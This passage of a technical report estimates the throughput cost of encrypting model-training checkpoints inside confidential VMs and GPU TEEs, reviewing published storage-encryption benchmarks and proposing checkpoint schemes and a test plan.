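Tests that did involve training mostly measured traffic between GPUs. That traffic caused the whole 10 to 13% slowdown that Asad and Grunseid found on eight B200s. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a training step on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the language model GPT-2-XL. Sending gradients in larger batches reduced the GPT-2-XL figure to 3.03 times. Neither study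 timed a checkpoint. The studies differ in their software and in how they divide the model among GPUs, so the gap between their results has no single obvious cause.

### The cipher

AES-GCM is fast enough for any interval considered here. Asad and Grunseid give a limit of 13.9 GB/s per core on a recent Intel Xeon, while Sommer and colleagues measured 4.2 GB/s in an SEV-SNP guest on an AMD processor. Neither figure comes from a training run. At 0.23 GB/s, a host therefore needs between 1.6% and 5.4% of one core during the drain. Encrypting its whole 13.7 GB share takes one to three seconds of processor time. (ITX avoids even this by encrypting in hardware at the speed of the link.)

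Running in a TEE barely slows encryption. The AMD machine ran AES-GCM at 4.38 GB/s on the host, 4.31 GB/s in an ordinary virtual machine and 4.22 GB/s in a CVM. Configuration matters more. AES ran at about half speed in CVMs that could not use the processor's special instructions for encryption and wide arithmetic.

Hashing can take more processor time than encryption. Sommer and colleagues measured SHA-256 at 1 GB/s per core in the CVM. A run that also hashes each shard before encrypting it, to guard against saving the wrong data, needs about 13.5 seconds of processor time per host for the hashing. The eight training processes can share this work and finish in under two seconds, but if a single background thread does it all, hashing might become the slowest part of the save.

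### Bounce buffers on the way to storage

After the program encrypts the checkpoint, the kernel copies the ciphertext into memory that the host can read. Sommer and colleagues found that this path gave an SEV-SNP guest at most 90% of an ordinary virtual machine's write speed and 77% of its read speed. A separate read test showed a larger gap:

| Read from one NVMe drive | Ordinary virtual machine | CVM |
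|---|---|---|
| No encryption | 13.4 GB/s | 6.6 GB/s |
| Disk encryption with AES-XTS | 10.3 GB/s | 4.1 GB/s |

Moving to a CVM cost more here than turning on disk encryption did.

Shared checkpoints travel over a network. *Policy-Compliant Cloud Storage Systems* (2026) measured network throughput with SEV-SNP guests. With 128 KB transfers, an ordinary virtual machine reached 145 Gbit/s and a CVM reached 102 Gbit/s, a loss of 30%. Both used vhost, which lets the host's kernel handle virtual network traffic more directly. Without vhost, both reached only 12 to 14 Gbit/s, so turning it off reduced throughput far more than confidential mode did. Even 12 Gbit/s, or 1.5 GB/s, is six times what each host in the example needs.

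Encryption can also replace one of the extra copies. CVM-Store encrypts data directly into the shared buffer, where it has to go anyway. In October 2026, Sommer and colleagues reported that CVM-Store saved the benchmark's 105 GB checkpoint at 6.5 GB/s, the same speed as an ordinary ext4 file system, while Rollbaccine reached 5.6 GB/s. This is the closest published test to an encrypted checkpoint save in a CVM, though it used one local drive, an SEV-SNP guest with 32 virtual cores, and no GPU.

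### Direct routes between devices

Confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, and a run may also lose GPUDirect Storage, which moves data between GPU memory and storage without a copy in CPU memory. There seems to be no published test of GPUDirect Storage in confidential mode. It needs an outside device to reach GPU memory, so an owner should assume that it doesn't work until NVIDIA documents otherwise.

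Losing direct transfer to storage matters less than it might seem, because it would put plaintext on the operator's storage unless the GPU encrypted the data first. Lee and colleagues point out that AES-GCM computes its tag sequentially, which suits a GPU badly. But if a shard were divided into about 1,630 chunks, each with its own tag, the GPU could work on many tags at once. This is only an idea and would need its own measurements.

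TDISP should eventually restore some of these routes. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that Intel's version adds the device to the CVM's trusted computing base. Asad and Grunseid report that their B200 system still lacked the necessary support in June 2026. With TDISP support for both the GPU and the network card, pinned memory and GPUDirect RDMA could work inside the protected domain.

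### Why older storage tests showed larger losses

Lustre's client encryption has a reputation for being slow. In its first tests, it reduced sequential write bandwidth by 30 to 35% and read bandwidth by 20 to 25%. The main reason was memory allocation rather than AES, because the client allocated temporary pages to hold the ciphertext for every write. Lustre's developers call these bounce pages, but they are ordinary client memory, unrelated to a CVM's bounce buffers.

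In October 2020, Whamcloud tested altered versions of the client to measure the slowdown from encryption and page allocation separately. Bandwidth fell by 10% when the client encrypted data without allocating new pages, and by 30% when it allocated the pages but skipped the encryption.

The fix was to reuse pages from a pool. In 2022, Whamcloud reported that this reduced the write loss to between 5 and 10% for transfers of at least 1 MB, and to 15% for smaller ones. Reads lost less than 10%. In the detailed results from that year, the loss with the normal code was 20%, so the pool probably doesn't account for the whole improvement since the first tests. At the time, the fix worked only with the encryption library bundled with Lustre, and the Linux kernel's library still needed a patch.

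Disk encryption had similar trouble with queues. In Cloudflare's *Speeding up Linux disk encryption* (2020), dm-crypt reduced the throughput of a disk simulated in memory from 1,126 to 147 MB/s, although the processor could run the cipher at about 1,800 MB/s. The engineers suspected dm-crypt's internal queues, since a write could pass through as many as four.

In 2023, the open-source project Sovereign Cloud Stack found that encryption reduced performance by up to 79% on hard disks and 83% on NVMe drives. The worst cases depended heavily on how the test issued its requests. For 1 MiB sequential writes to one NVMe drive, encryption reduced bandwidth by 77% when the program waited for each write to finish, but by only 0.1% with 32 requests in progress.

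| Test | Set-up | Loss from encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, 2020 | dm-crypt on a simulated disk, one 4 KB request at a time | 87% |
| Whamcloud, first tests | Lustre client, sequential transfers | 30–35% of writes, 20–25% of reads |
| Whamcloud, 2022 | One 20-core Lustre client, 20 NVMe drives over InfiniBand, reused pages | 5–10% of large writes, under 10% of reads |
| SCS, 2023 | LUKS on hard disks and NVMe drives, alone and combined | Up to 83%, but 0–6% on one NVMe drive with 32 large requests in progress |
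| Sommer and colleagues, 2026 | CVM-Store in an SEV-SNP guest, one NVMe drive, 105 GB checkpoint | None on saves |

None of these tests trained a model, and only the last used a CVM. The older percentages are useful as history, but a designer shouldn't apply them to a new system. A test of current Lustre encryption inside a CVM would be much more informative, but nobody seems to have published one.

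### Every ten minutes or every minute

The table shows how different losses in throughput from encryption would affect the example, assuming its storage accepts 233 GB/s before encryption. The last column also assumes that hosts can hold only one unsent checkpoint, so training has to wait if that checkpoint hasn't fully reached storage when the next one is due.

| Bandwidth lost | Time to drain | Overlap at 10 minutes | Overlap at 1 minute | Time spent waiting at 1 minute |
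|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 s | 10% | 100% | None |
| 10% | 67 s | 11% | 111% | 10% |
| 35% | 92 s | 15% | 154% | 35% |
| 79% | 286 s | 48% | 476% | 79% |

At a 10-minute interval, Lustre's original 35% loss causes no stalls, and even the worst hard-disk result leaves half the interval free. At a one-minute interval, the storage must write at 233 GB/s to finish in time. To reach that speed after a 35% loss, it would need to write at 359 GB/s unencrypted. One of the benchmark systems described earlier writes at 337 GB/s, which is fast enough without encryption but would be too slow after a 35% loss.

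Whether such frequent saves are worthwhile depends on how long each one pauses the GPUs. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *GoCkpt*, derive the interval that wastes the least time:

best interval = √(2 × pause per save / failures per second)

With four failures a day and a pause of 0.17 seconds, the formula gives a best interval of 86 seconds. The run would then lose about 0.4% of its time to pauses and repeated work, compared with 1.4% at a 10-minute interval, which saves about 2,000 GPU-hours a day. If the GPU copy runs at 3.5 GB/s, the best interval rises to 145 seconds. But the formula leaves out the drain, and saving 14 TB every 86 seconds requires at least 163 GB/s from shared storage.

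### Remedies for frequent saves

Asynchronous saving lets the GPUs keep training while their state is copied to the host. Confidential mode interferes with this by making the program wait for each copy. Asad and Grunseid solved the same problem for inference by moving the wait to a separate thread, which reduced the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as in ordinary mode. The method should also work for checkpoints, but they didn't test it on them.

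Local drives can handle most of the frequent saves. At CVM-Store's speed, a host could write its encrypted share of a checkpoint in 2.1 seconds. The run could save locally every minute and send every tenth checkpoint to shared storage, which would bring the overlap back to 10%.

Larger writes help both inside and outside the CVM. The program can send 64 chunks in one request while still encrypting each 1 MiB chunk separately, which lets a later reader fetch a single chunk. It should also reuse its buffers and keep several requests in progress.

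Spreading the work over all the GPUs matters more in confidential mode, because each GPU has its own encrypted link and a program can't speed up a link by adding threads. Suppose the example holds 32 copies of its state, each spread over 256 GPUs. If only one copy's GPUs did the saving, each would have to move 55 GB, which takes 5.5 seconds at 10 GB/s. With the work split among all the GPUs, it takes 0.17 seconds.

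#### GoCkpt: one save across several steps

GoCkpt divides the state into parts and copies one during each training step. Because the parts come from different steps, the GPUs also send the gradients for every part they have already copied. The CPU uses these gradients to repeat the optimizer's updates until all the parts match the newest step.

The method saves time because gradients take up 2 bytes per parameter, compared with 14 for the full state. Suppose a copy takes as long as *N* training steps. A method that can hide only one step's worth of copying pauses training for *N* − 1 steps. GoCkpt pauses only for the gradients:

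pause = (1 + 2 + … + (*N* − 1)) / 7 = *N*(*N* − 1) / 14 steps

For *N* = 7, the pause falls from six steps to three. A second version, GoCkpt-O, overlaps most of the remaining pause with the next forward pass. Zhang and colleagues tested both in real training on V100S and H100 GPUs, but they don't mention confidential mode. With an 8-billion-parameter model on four H100s, GoCkpt ran 2.0 to 3.1% slower than an ideal system with no checkpoint overhead.

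GoCkpt relies on pinned memory and on copies that run independently of training, and confidential mode interferes with both. At *N* = 7 it also sends 43% more data across the encrypted link. It would help little in the example, since 1.7 GB per GPU can easily be copied within an eight-second step like the one in ByteDance's large text job. It would be more useful in a run with fewer GPUs, each holding much more state.

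#### Checkmate: a save at every step

*Checkmate*, by Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues, avoids copying the model and optimizer state from the GPUs. In data-parallel training, hosts already send each other gradients at every step. Checkmate marks one complete set of these gradients, and programmable network switches send a duplicate to a group of CPU servers, called shadow nodes. The shadow nodes hold their own copy of the state and apply the same updates as the GPUs.

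The system saved a checkpoint at every step without measurably slowing training on 12 nodes with A100 GPUs and up to four shadow nodes. For a small image model, Bhardwaj and colleagues stopped training at every second step and restored it from the shadow node. The loss curve matched that of an uninterrupted run. A100 GPUs have no confidential mode, so these results don't include its overhead.

A confidential version would need attested shadow nodes, because each one holds part of the model in plaintext. It would also need different encryption, because a shadow node can't read the duplicated traffic if two hosts encrypt it with a key that only they share. Bhardwaj and colleagues add that cloud customers usually can't program the switches.

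In confidential mode, gradients already pass through the CPU on their way to another host, so the CVM could encrypt a second copy for a shadow node itself instead of relying on the switches. This is an inference and would need testing. For 1 trillion parameters, the gradients come to 2 TB per step. At eight seconds per step, each host would send an extra 0.24 GB/s, about as much as it would for a full checkpoint every minute, and a failure would lose only about one step of work. The shadow nodes keep their state in memory, so the run would still need encrypted checkpoints in storage in case of a power failure.

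### A test plan

The owner should run the same training job in ordinary and in confidential mode, each with storage encryption on and off. The runs without encryption must use artificial weights and data because the operator can read them. Random numbers are better than zeros, which a storage system might compress. For each combination, the owner should time:

1. The copy from GPU to host memory, first with one GPU and then with all eight, in pieces from 4 KB to 64 MB.
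2. Encryption and hashing of 13.7 GB already in memory, with no writing.
3. Writing 13.7 GB of prepared ciphertext per host, first from one host and then from all 1,024.
4. A complete save, with separate times for the GPU pause and for the drain up to the manifest's commit.
5. Training steps with no save in progress, during the GPU copy, and during the drain.

Switching off one part at a time, as Whamcloud did, also helps. Bhardwaj and colleagues excluded storage from their measurement by comparing systems on a file system that discards everything written to it.

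Some common measurement tools don't work correctly in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid warn that the GPU's usual event timers can return negative times and that NVIDIA's profiler stops tracing GPU work. They used wall-clock time or the GPU's global timer instead. They also restarted the machine between runs because leftover state from earlier work had made a 2% slowdown look like 16%. Debug mode gives more detail but slows the system, so its results shouldn't be used as performance figures.

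A checkpoint is incomplete until the slowest host finishes, so average times can hide the delays that matter most. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* recommends reporting the slowest 5% and 1% of requests, along with link transfer time and GPU utilization. The same measurements would suit checkpoints.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU copy stays near 10 GB/s however many threads it uses | One core handles each GPU's encrypted link | Spread the state over more GPUs |
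| The GPU copy is far slower than that | Many small transfers | Gather tensors into large buffers |
| Training steps lengthen only during the GPU copy | The program waits for the copy | Move the wait to a separate thread |
| Encryption in memory runs at half the expected speed | The CVM lacks the processor's AES or AVX-512 instructions | Correct the CVM's processor settings |
| Encryption is fast, but one core stays fully busy | A single thread computes all the hashes | Divide the hashing among processes |
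| Encryption and prepared writes are each fast, but together they are slow | Memory allocation or queues | Reuse buffers and keep more requests in progress |
| Prepared ciphertext is slow to write only from a CVM | Bounce buffers or network settings | Use larger transfers and check vhost |
| Encryption slows only storage that compresses data | Ciphertext doesn't compress | Compress before encrypting |
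| Training is slower even when no save is in progress | Encrypted traffic between GPUs, or the cost of sending the GPU commands | Treat it as a training cost |

One host is enough for the first two tests, so the owner can run them before renting the cluster. The full-scale write test needs all 1,024 hosts, because storage that serves one host at full speed may slow down when a thousand write at once.
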